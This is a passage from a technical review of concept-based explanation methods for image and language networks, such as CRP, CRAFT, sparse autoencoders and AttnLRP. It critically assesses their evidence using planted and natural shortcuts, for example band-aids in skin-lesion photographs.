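$$a = \sum_k u_k d_k \qquad R_k = u_k \,(d_k \cdot c)$$

The following methods all use such directions, but find them in different ways.

#### Concept vectors from labelled examples

One can find a direction for "stripes" by training a linear classifier to tell the activations for pictures of striped things from those for random other pictures. The concept vector is the direction in which the classifier's score for "stripes" rises fastest. TCAV's score for the concept reflects only $d_k \cdot c$, the class score's response to this direction, and leaves out the amount $u_k$. The zebra class score could be very sensitive to stripes even in a picture without any, so the sensitivity has to be multiplied by the amount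 of the concept to give a contribution.

This approach finds only the concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. A classifier may also be able to detect stripes from activations that the network doesn't use for the class. The formula correctly gives the direction a relevance of 0 in that case, because the class score wouldn't respond to it. If most of the striped pictures show animals, the direction may partly represent animals, which is harder to notice.

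Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA, which uses no concept labels, with IBD, an earlier method that learns concept directions from labelled pictures and divides a prediction among them. On a ResNet18 that recognises scenes, DRSA scored 2.16, IBD 2.57 and random subspaces 3.23, where lower is better. When they replaced $c$ with the activations, so that DRSA ignored how the output responds, it scored 2.40, which cut its lead over IBD by more than half.

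#### Matrix factorisation

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find directions without labels. They take the images that a network assigns to one class, including any it gets wrong, and cut them into crops. They average each channel's activations over each crop and collect the results in a matrix $A$, with one row for each crop. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

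$$\min_{U \ge 0,\, W \ge 0} \frac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the concept directions, and $U$ contains the amount of each concept in each crop. Neither matrix can have negative entries, so concepts only add to each other. The crops with the largest amounts of a concept are its example images. If a concept is hard to understand, the method takes the 10% of crops with the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer, which divides the concept into sub-concepts. In a test where people had to spot a crop from a different concept, they succeeded slightly more often with sub-concepts, though the improvement was not statistically significant for machine-learning experts.

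Unlike CRP, CRAFT measures a concept's importance by its total Sobol index, for which it multiplies the amounts of all concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1. For the dog score from earlier, to which "fur" contributed 4, "eye" 2 and "grass" −1, the indices are proportional to the squares of the contributions:

$$\frac{16}{21} = 76\% \qquad \frac{4}{21} = 19\% \qquad \frac{1}{21} = 5\%$$

"Fur" looks more dominant than in CRP, where it had 57% of the absolute relevance. "Grass" has a positive index although it lowered the score. Sobol indices can account for concepts that only matter in combination, but they don't divide a score into amounts and aren't directly comparable with relevances.

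For example, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", and Fel and colleagues suggest that people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow. As in CRP, people named these concepts after looking at example crops, so the network might be responding to any thick, pale, creased fabric, not ski pants in particular.

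#### Sparse autoencoders

Matrix factorisation and DRSA usually learn separate concepts for each class. A sparse autoencoder learns one list of features for all images, and this list is usually much longer than the list of channels. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the standard equations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d)\big) \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z - b_h$$

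Here $h$ contains the original activations, $z$ the features and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction of $h$, while $b_d$ and $b_h$ are learned constants. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the feature activations, so only a few features are active at a time. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature's direction. The feature's relevance under the plain rule is therefore its activation times the score's response to that direction. The remaining relevance goes to $b_d$ and the reconstruction error, so part of the score may not be attributed to any feature.

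When an autoencoder has more features than channels, there can be many ways to write the same activations. Suppose that the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activations are (3, 1) again. The autoencoder could write them as 3 of the first feature and 1 of the second, or as 2 of the first and 1.41 of the third. Both are exact and use two features. If $y$ is still the sum of the two channels, the relevances are 3 and 1 in the first version and 2 and 2 in the second. Training favors the second version because its feature activations add up to 3.41 instead of 4. This may produce features that are easier to interpret, but it doesn't take the class score into account.

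Several recent papers apply sparse autoencoders to vision models. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the features these autoencoders learn can correspond to object parts, textures and other attributes, but the field lacks tests on complex images for which the right concepts are known. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that showing the images with the highest activations works only for features that respond to something in one place. It also reports features that don't, so replacing channels with features doesn't remove the problems with CRP's example images.

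*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the features, then sets the features with the largest weights for a class to zero and measures the fall in accuracy for that class. This ablation shows whether the probe uses information about the class from those features. An existing classifier built on the same activations could use different information, so one would have to repeat the ablation and measure its effect on that classifier's output.

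### When methods name different concepts

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which different methods rank different concepts first for the same class and network. For the "rabbit" class in a ResNet-34, CRAFT's top concept was the head, while that of the paper's own method, also called FACE, was the fur on the body. For "gray hair" in a network trained on celebrity photographs, CRAFT's example images highlighted hair, ICE's (an earlier factorisation method) highlighted the forehead, and FACE's highlighted other facial features.

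They attribute the disagreement to how the methods choose directions. CRAFT and ICE only try to reconstruct the activations, and a small error in the activations can cause a large error in the prediction. The researchers took images that the network had classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, and found that only 40% of the images of trains were still classified correctly. FACE adds a penalty for changing the network's class probabilities:

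$$\min_{U \ge 0,\, W \ge 0} \frac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \, \text{KL}\big(h(A) \,\Vert\, h(U W^\top)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the last part of the network, KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To compare the methods, the researchers removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the ResNet-34's accuracy fell. Higher scores are better.

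| Method | ImageNet | COCO | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.484 | 0.632 | 0.365 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.691 | 0.604 |
| FACE | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.635 |

FACE did best on all three datasets, and also when Bhusal and colleagues added concepts back instead of removing them. This supports using the network's predictions to choose directions. It doesn't establish that the network recognises rabbits by their body fur, because the ImageNet score is an average over ten classes. The evidence for the "gray hair" example is weaker still, because it comes from CelebA, where FACE beat CRAFT by only 0.031, less than CRAFT's standard deviation of 0.036 between runs. Bhusal and colleagues nevertheless write that the model actually relies on facial features. They didn't include CRP in the comparison.

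Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests, partly because it is unclear how to remove one concept without affecting others. They instead test whether an explanation is enough to calculate the network's output. For each class, they multiply the amount of each concept by its stated importance, add up the results, and compare these totals with the real logits. ICE's own test uses the reconstructed activations and ignores the importances, so it gives a perfect score even if the importances are random, and it couldn't have detected a wrong ranking of "head" and "fur".

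They applied their test to seven methods on a ResNet50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class. The error in the table is the share of probability that an explanation assigns to the wrong classes, so 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often the explanation's highest-scoring class matched the network's.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
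| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

MCD and HU-MCD represent concepts as subspaces instead of single directions. The sparse autoencoder did best here, but MCD beat it on a network that predicts facial attributes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network.

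CRAFT did worse than ICE in Kumar and Ahuja's test but better in Bhusal and colleagues' deletion test. The two tests use different networks and data, and they also measure different things. CRAFT learns its concepts for a class only from images of that class, so they fit images of other classes badly, and Kumar and Ahuja's test includes those errors. Including them is reasonable for judging an explanation of the whole network, but too strict if one only wants to know why the network classified an image of a rabbit as a rabbit.

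Kumar and Ahuja's test applies only to the final layer, where the logits are weighted sums of the activations. CRP's channels would do very well there if all of them were used, because under the plain rule their relevances add up to each logit, apart from the bias. An explanation that shows five channels would leave out what the others contributed, and the test could measure how much. The test can't be applied to the middle layer of the flicker explanation, because the logits aren't a weighted sum of those channels' activations.

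## Does CRP find features that a model is known to rely on?

Channels may not be the best units for describing a network, but people could still use them to notice that it relies on the wrong feature. The clearest way to test this is with a network known to rely on a particular feature. Researchers can make one by planting a shortcut. They add something irrelevant to the training images of certain classes, so that the network learns to use it to predict those classes. They can then measure how much a prediction depends on the shortcut by removing it from the test image, without using any explanation method.

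### A black border

Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study of this kind in September 2022. They fine-tuned two copies of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For the first network, they added a black border nine pixels wide only to images from 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border helped to predict the label. For the second, they added it to every image, so it carried no information about the class. They then put the border on test images from the 30 classes and generated explanations from both networks. Cropping the border off these images lowered the logit by 31.2% on average in the first network, but by only 0.3% in the second.

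The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and didn't need any knowledge of AI. Each saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected each prediction. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five methods. Four of the methods showed a single heatmap: LRP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values for patches of the image). The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer, each with a conditional heatmap, a masked copy of the input, masked reference images and a short text label.

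| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

The last two columns show the participants' own ratings. People who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, although they performed barely better than chance. People who saw CRP gave the lowest ratings for clarity, perhaps because they had more to take in.

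The CRP group recognised that the border mattered in 89.1% of the cases where it did, and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it didn't. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for Integrated Gradients.

The comparison with LRP is the most informative because CRP uses the same backward pass and its conditional heatmaps add up to the LRP heatmap. The 24-percentage-point gap must therefore come from what CRP adds. CRP's several additions include labels that MILAN suggested and the researchers refined, and a label that mentioned a border would have revealed the answer. Testing a sixth group with unlabeled CRP explanations would have shown how much the labels helped.

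The task was also easier than a real audit. Participants knew which feature to look for, and they saw only clear cases, in which cropping the border either lowered the logit by at least 20% or changed it by less than 2%. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the feature in advance may have affected the result, and suggest testing whether people can find problems they haven't been told about.

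False alarms would also be a bigger problem in an audit. The CRP group wrongly said the border had an effect in 27% of the cases where it had none. Half of the explanations in the study came from the network that relied on the border, so about 76% of the group's "yes" answers were right. If only one prediction in twenty had relied on it, the same error rates would make about 15% of the "yes" answers right. Some of these errors may come from the heatmaps rather than the readers, since the researchers noticed that heatmaps sometimes put too much relevance on the border even for the network that hadn't learned to use it.

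The study shows that CRP explanations contain usable information about the border. It doesn't show that the four channels had the right scores, because people can make good decisions from an explanation that misdescribes the model, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of randomly highlighted words.

### Watermarks and swimming trunks

Achtibat and colleagues found watermarks in ImageNet that had not been planted. They started with a photograph of a safe, where the ordinary heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle that contained a watermark. They ranked the channels of a VGG-16 layer by their relevance within this band. ActMax images suggested that the top channels, including channel 361, respond to white strokes in general, while RelMax images suggested that the network uses them mainly for written characters.

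The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the band one after another and recorded the probabilities of the four most likely classes. They found that the watermark channels helped the prediction but weren't decisive, and concluded that the network works correctly on safes without watermarks. The test doesn't show this, because the watermark was still in the picture and channels outside the top 20 could have responded to it. Photographs of safes without a watermark would be a better test.

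Next, they searched for other classes to which channel 361 was highly relevant. This led them to the watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops and can openers, and to similar ones in "screw" and "mosquito net". The channel was also highly relevant to "puma", where it responded to whiskers, and to "spider web", where it responded to the web. Removing the channel might therefore harm legitimate predictions, so the researchers suggest correcting the affected classes individually.

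The search found a real flaw in the dataset, since the watermarks are visible in the photographs. There is less evidence that all these classes depend on the watermark, because the ablation tested only the "safe" class. Relevance also passes through three later convolutional layers before it reaches channel 361. If z-plus loses much of the class information in those layers, the channel could receive relevance for almost any class whose photographs contain a watermark. A more direct test would be to add the watermark to clean photographs of various objects and measure how the scores for "whistle" and "mop" change.

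Achtibat and colleagues also did an ablation on the image of the man in the water, which the network labelled "swimming trunk". They had inferred from the explanation that the network used his body and the water instead of the trunks. They ranked the channels by relevance on his skin, switched off the top 20 in turn, and found that the probability of "swimming trunk" fell quickly. They regard this as verifying the shortcut.

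The first five channels in that ranking are the same five that ranked highest in the explanation of the whole image, and two of them represent water. The test therefore didn't separate skin from water. Confidence would probably also have fallen quickly without any shortcut. In the filter-flipping test on the same layer, switching off the 14 most relevant channels cut confidence by 85% on average, whatever the photographs showed. The ablation is good evidence that these channels supported the prediction, but it doesn't show that the trunks contributed nothing. Painting over the trunks or photographing a pair lying on a table could test that.

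One of the male researchers put on a blonde hairpiece, and their face classifier labelled his photograph "female". They attribute this to a stereotype about hairstyles that the network had learned. A matching photograph without the hairpiece would show whether the hairpiece changed the label.

### Band-aids on skin lesions

ISIC 2019 is a collection of photographs for training networks to recognise skin diseases. Many of the photographs show colourful band-aids, mostly beside harmless lesions, and earlier work had shown that networks trained on the collection use them. Researchers therefore knew about this shortcut independently of CRP, and nobody had planted it.

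Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on the collection and found a channel for "colorful band-aid" (248) in the last convolutional layer and one for "yellow" (12) in the first. In their example photograph, each was the most relevant channel in its layer. To see whether band-aids affected predictions, they added the activations of a band-aid to 160 photographs that didn't contain one. If $Z_m$ contains a layer's activations for such a photograph and $Z_p$ those for a photograph with a band-aid, the new activations are

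$$Z_m(\alpha) = Z_m + \alpha M \circ (Z_p - Z_m)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the band-aid is and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. For example, if a channel's activation is 1 on the skin and 9 on the band-aid, the new activation at that position is 5 when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

As $\alpha$ rose, the score for melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole, increased the most, and the score for melanoma fell the most. In some photographs this changed the predicted class, so the model could classify a melanoma with a band-aid beside it as a mole. The relevance of channel 248 and two other band-aid channels also rose. Inserting the band-aid in earlier layers had a similar effect, which in the researchers' example was stronger in layers closer to the input.

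An inserted band-aid could also lower the melanoma score by covering part of the lesion, but the reverse experiment makes it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. Replacing the band-aid with plain skin in 25 other photographs lowered the score for moles and the relevance of channel 248. Together, the two experiments are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the swimming-trunk ablation. They support the conclusion that the network uses band-aids, as channel 248's pictures had suggested, but they don't show how much of the effect depends on that channel. Copying only channel 248's activations would test this.

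*S²COPE* (2026) introduces another way to find such a shortcut, by generating concept descriptions for a set of images. The paper tests the method on 29,967 skin images in which coloured patches are associated with harmless lesions. Without any information about the patches, the method produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". These are easier for a person to interpret than a row of cropped photographs. But they describe what is in the dataset, so whether a given network uses it still has to be tested.

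### Objects and their surroundings

CRP normally starts from a single class score, but some networks produce many outputs for one picture. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and a detection network draws boxes around objects and labels each box. L-CRP, developed by Dreyer and colleagues, adapts CRP to these networks by changing only where the backward pass starts. For segmentation, it starts from the scores of all pixels that the network assigned to the chosen class, or of those in a smaller region, such as the wheels of a bus. For detection, it starts from the class score of one box, so the explanation applies to one object even if the picture shows several.

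The researchers ran their channel-removal tests, in which relevance identified influential channels better than activation, on these networks. In the paper's 2023 workshop version, which gives slightly different scores, activation came last on all four networks even when the researchers restored channels instead of removing them. Epsilon was the best of the three LRP rules on every network in the removal test, and Grad-CAM's channel scores, which this version also includes, did best on DeepLabV3+.

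Because the datasets also contain outlines or boxes for the objects, Dreyer and colleagues could measure whether a channel contributes through the object or its surroundings. They define a channel's context score for a class as the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object, averaged over $n$ images:

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\text{positive relevance outside the object in image } j}{\text{all positive relevance in image } j}$$

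If a conditional heatmap has a relevance of 6 inside the box and 4 outside it, the score for that image is 0.4. The score depends on the class. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responds to a wavy texture, which can belong to a blanket, a bird's feathers or the water around a boat.

To check these scores, the researchers replaced the backgrounds with grey, random colours or noise, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. If the context scores are accurate, channels with high scores should change the most. L-CRP's scores had a correlation of 69.4% with the measured changes, compared with 66.8% for relevance maps taken directly from the hidden layer, 65.1% for activation maps and 24.7% for Grad-CAM. L-CRP's scores typically differed from the measured changes by 16 to 20 percentage points, depending on the network, and those from activation maps by 36 to 48 points. Activation maps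 overestimate how much a channel uses the background, partly because the channel also responds to other objects of the same kind. In a picture of several giraffes, a giraffe-skin channel is active on all of them, even when only one is being explained.

This is some of the best evidence that conditional heatmaps put relevance roughly in the right place, but it only tests whether they separate an object from its background, not a bird's eye from the stripe beside it. The check also depends on LRP, because it measures changes in relevance rather than in the network's output. Relevance scales with the output, so if a grey background halves an object's score, even a channel that uses only the object can lose half its relevance.

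According to L-CRP, YOLOv6 relied partly on dogs to recognise frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the dog from a picture by filling in the area, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the logit for "frisbee" by about 6% in pictures that contained a dog, and had no significant effect in pictures without one. This second result rules out the possibility that the channels mattered for all frisbees, which the ablation for the swimming trunks couldn't do.

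A 6% drop seems small if removing the dog can make the network miss the frisbee. The picture without the dog is a single example, possibly one in which the network was unsure to begin with. The dog may also have contributed through channels that the researchers did not switch off. In that case, L-CRP found a real dependence but showed only part of it.

They ran the same kind of test with people and surfboards. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, so a network is more likely to use people as evidence for surfboards than the reverse. Switching off the person channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off the surfboard channels affected person detections. In some pictures, switching off three background channels made the network miss the surfboard. One could have predicted the larger effect on surfboard detections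 from the training data, without seeing any explanations.

### Finding shortcuts without knowing where to look

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) combined CRP with methods for correcting a network. People look for suspicious concepts, label the images that contain them, retrain the network and test it again, repeating the process if necessary. The researchers, several of whom had helped to develop CRP, applied this process to ISIC 2019 and to X-rays of children's hands, from which a network estimates bone age. They also planted the words "Clever Hans" in some training images of one class in each dataset.

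CRP's example images revealed the planted text, as well as band-aids, rulers and marks drawn on the skin. In the X-rays they revealed a less obvious feature, the lead letter "L" that radiologists place next to the hand to mark which side it is. All the hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a small child's hand, and the network could estimate age from the letter's size.

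The researchers had also used SpRAy, which groups the explanations of many images and looks for unusual groups. It found the band-aids but not the "L" markers. SpRAy can miss a shortcut that doesn't produce a separate group of explanations, but someone using CRP to look through the channels may still notice it in the reference images. We can't tell from one example how often CRP finds a shortcut that SpRAy misses, or how many shortcuts both miss.

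Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, planted a wider range of shortcuts. They put a microscope-like black circle around melanomas, a timestamp on pictures of diseased digestive tracts, extra brightness in chest X-rays of people with enlarged hearts, and noise in one lead of heart recordings. They grouped images and channels by relevance to look for outliers. At least one method revealed each shortcut, but no method was best for all of them. The timestamp and the noise didn't clearly stand out as outliers, because a shortcut that dominates the network's behaviour is no longer unusual. Looking for odd channels can therefore fail when the network relies most heavily on a shortcut. The channel groups didn't clearly show the brightness either, though grouping the images did.

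The 2025 study also compared single channels with concept vectors, which combine many channels, at finding images that contain a shortcut. The concept vectors generally separated these images from clean ones better, even though the study used the best single channel for each shortcut, chosen on separate validation images. This is evidence that a shortcut is often spread over several channels, and that a single channel labeled "band-aid" or "ruler" will miss some of the affected images.

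Concept vectors can also partly represent things that occur together with the concept, like the animals in pictures of stripes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that this often happens even when a vector very accurately separates images with the concept from images without it. If a "band-aid" vector partly detected the harmless-looking moles beside the band-aids, suppressing the vector would remove useful evidence.

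Planting a shortcut usually shows whether a method finds it, but not whether the method gives it the right importance. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tests whether methods assign the right importance, using simulated images where the causes of the image and the label are known, with one true signal and two misleading ones. Methods that score each concept separately gave too much importance to the misleading concepts, and the error grew as these became more strongly correlated with the label. CRP doesn't score concepts by correlation, so it doesn't necessarily make this mistake. But a person who names a channel from its reference images can easily make it, because two features that always occur together will both appear in those images.

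### Correcting the network

Trying to train a network to ignore a shortcut also tests the explanation that identified it. If the network really relied on the feature, ignoring it should improve predictions on images where the feature is misleading. In the 2023 study, Pahde and colleagues added each shortcut to test images from all classes and measured accuracy before and after correction.

RRR ("Right for the Right Reasons") uses a mask that marks the shortcut's pixels. During retraining, it penalises the network if the output is sensitive to those pixels:

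$$\text{penalty} = \frac{|\nabla f| \cdot M}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert \, \lVert M \rVert}$$

Here $\nabla f$ contains the gradient of the predicted class's logit at each pixel and $M$ is the mask. If an image has two pixels with gradients 3 and 4, and the shortcut covers the second, the penalty is 4/5 = 0.8. If the second gradient falls to 0, so does the penalty.

The other method, a-ClArC, represents the shortcut as a concept vector and adds this vector to the activations of all training images. The shortcut then no longer helps distinguish the classes, so the network learns to ignore it.

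The table gives results for the planted text in the skin images. Relevance is the share of the LRP heatmap that lies on the text.

| Network | Correction | Relevance on the text | Accuracy with text on every image | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
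| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

Before correction, the text was highly relevant in all three networks and severely reduced their accuracy, so the heatmaps correctly showed a serious problem. After correction, relevance is a much less reliable guide to how much the text affects predictions. In the VGG-16, RRR removed most of the relevance from the text, but the network still got two thirds of the images with text wrong. In the EfficientNet, a-ClArC left the relevance almost unchanged, but accuracy on these images rose from 30.2% to 79.4%.

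The VGG-16 result isn't surprising, because RRR penalises gradients on the text, and training that targets something so similar can improve a heatmap. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the text was too strong a signal in this network, and that they would have needed to retrain more than its last fully connected layers. They suggest that a-ClArC encourages the network to find other evidence without directly penalising its use of the text. If so, the heatmap might still be right. For example, the text could add 4 to the score of the wrong class both before and after correction, but the prediction would become correct if the lesion added 6 to the correct class instead of 2.

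The propagation rules may also play a part, because only the last layers changed, and such changes can have little effect on a heatmap when the layers below use z-plus. This can't be the whole explanation, since RRR retrained the same layers and did reduce the relevance. Someone who wants to know whether a correction worked should add the shortcut to test images and measure accuracy, not just check whether the heatmap has moved.

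Correcting natural shortcuts made less difference. RRR reduced the relevance on band-aids in the VGG-16 from 45.5% to 14.3%, but accuracy on images with added band-aids rose only from 71.5% to 74.4%, and accuracy on the original images fell from 80.1% to 78.0%. The added band-aids sometimes covered parts of the lesion, so even a network that ignored band-aids might not have matched its accuracy on the original images. The researchers also corrected the VGG-16 for skin marks, band-aids and rulers one after another. After the third round, accuracy had risen by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points on images with each shortcut and had hardly changed on the original images.

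*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) later compared several correction methods. It used small datasets in which the shortcut almost always accompanied the label, even in the images used to choose each method's settings. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates slightly altered images that change the network's answer and adds them to the training data. Bender had helped to develop this method, so the comparison isn't independent. The method doesn't use CRP, so its success is little evidence about whether CRP's scores are right.

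Most of the other methods need labels for which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried using SpRAy to get these labels instead of labeling by hand, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and with very few counterexamples. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because the shortcut and the label disagreed in so few of the validation images. In *S²COPE*, filtering caught 83.4% of the images containing the patches, and 95.5% of the images it caught did contain them. But after the researchers retrained a classifier on the filtered data, inserting a patch still made it misclassify 59.9% of the malignant lesions it had previously got right, down from 74.9%.

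Looking through channels one at a time also takes a lot of work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) notes that most earlier methods depend on people inspecting explanations, and proposes an automatic search in a vision transformer. The search maps how the network's concepts are connected and looks for ones that the network uses for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased images. Its reported examples are for "freight car" and "hummingbird". An automatic search could cover far more concepts than a person, but each one it finds would need to be tested as the band-aids were, by adding or removing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes.

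## Does the method carry over to transformers and language models?

LRP's rules divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. This suits convolutional networks, which consist mostly of weighted sums and ReLUs. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which also multiply and divide quantities that they compute from the input. The relevance of a product can be divided in more than one sensible way, so anyone using CRP on a transformer first has to choose one.

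A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. A vision transformer does the same with small patches of an image. Each layer updates the lists first with attention, which moves information between tokens, and then with an MLP, a small network of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. The model also repeatedly rescales the lists, which is called normalisation.

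### Products and ratios

Attention computes a weighted average of numbers, called values, that come from different tokens. Training fixes the weights of a convolution, but attention calculates new weights for every input. It scores how well each pair of tokens matches, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Both the weights and the values therefore depend on the input.

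Suppose a model multiplies two activations, 2 and 3, and their product has a relevance of 6. If we treat one activation as a fixed weight, the plain rule gives all 6 to the other. Gradient times activation gives 6 to each, for a total of 12.

Normalisation has the opposite problem, because it loses relevance. One common version divides a list of numbers by its root mean square, which turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13). Since scaling all the inputs by the same positive factor doesn't change the output, gradient times activation gives the inputs a total relevance of zero. Real models add a small constant to the divisor, but with common settings the bias still absorbs more than 99% of the relevance, as Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP*.

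### The rules in AttnLRP

AttnLRP extends LRP to transformers, and several of its developers had also introduced CRP. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. For example, if the product 2 × 3 has a relevance of 6, each factor gets 3. Shapley values give the same split if both factors start at zero. Setting one factor to its actual value leaves the product at zero, and then setting the other raises it to 6, so each factor's effect is 3 when averaged over the two possible orders.

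An attention output is a sum of such products. AttnLRP divides its relevance among the products as the plain rule would, and then halves each share. Suppose an output of 5 has a relevance of 5 and comes from two tokens:

| Token | Weight | Value | Product | Relevance of weight | Relevance of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

CP-LRP, an earlier method from 2022, treats attention weights as constants, so it assigns all the relevance to the values and none to the weights. Its explanations show which tokens contributed, but not what led the model to attend to them.

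For normalisation, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged. It does the same for the functions that replace ReLUs in transformers. Softmax has its own rule:

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a score before the softmax, $s_i$ is the resulting weight, and $R'_i$ is the weight's relevance. In the example, scores of 1.10 and 0 produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first score gets a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second gets 0. The first score's relevance is negative because raising that score would take weight away from the second token, which has the higher value. The weights had a total relevance of 2.5, so a bias term absorbs the difference of 2.91.

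Scores of 2.10 and 1 would produce the same weights, but the rule would, oddly, give them relevances of −0.79 and 0.38.

Achtibat and colleagues derive these rules from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Sixt and Landgraf found too flexible to show that a rule is right.

### Testing the rules on inputs

To test AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. They scored each method by the gap between the two removal curves, as Blücher and colleagues recommend. Higher scores in the table are better.

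| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | | |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

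AttnLRP did best on all three tasks. On the vision transformer, nearly all of its lead over the original CP-LRP came from using the gamma rule in the linear layers, and the attention rules added only 0.13. The attention rules made more difference in the language model. These tests evaluate the scores of input tokens and image patches, so they don't show whether the scores of hidden neurons are right.

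*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes equal splitting because its results depend on the order of multiplication. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero makes the product zero, so removal gives all three the same importance. The researchers also built two small digit classifiers that compute the same function in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and almost none with the effect of removing each pixel.

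In BERT, an older language model, the correlation between a word's relevance and the effect of removing it was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP on sentences from film reviews. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the correlations were practically equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

The effect of removing one word is an imperfect standard because several words can express the same opinion. When You and colleagues removed many words in order of importance, ranking words by their individual effects scored 0.78 on the sentences, compared with 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP. On the longer reviews, it scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 and 6.75 for the two LRP methods.

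The choice between the two attention rules is therefore still open. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses CP-LRP on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, because it conserved relevance substantially better than the equal split. Comparisons with CP-LRP also depend on the implementation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the MLPs.

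### Neurons, features and the next word

A language model outputs a logit for every token that could come next, so the backward pass starts from a token's logit instead of a class's. It can also start from the difference between two tokens' logits, which shows why the model scored one higher than the other. The closest equivalent of a channel is an MLP neuron, which has an activation at every token, just as a channel has one at every position in an image. Researchers also use whole attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) or the features of sparse autoencoders.

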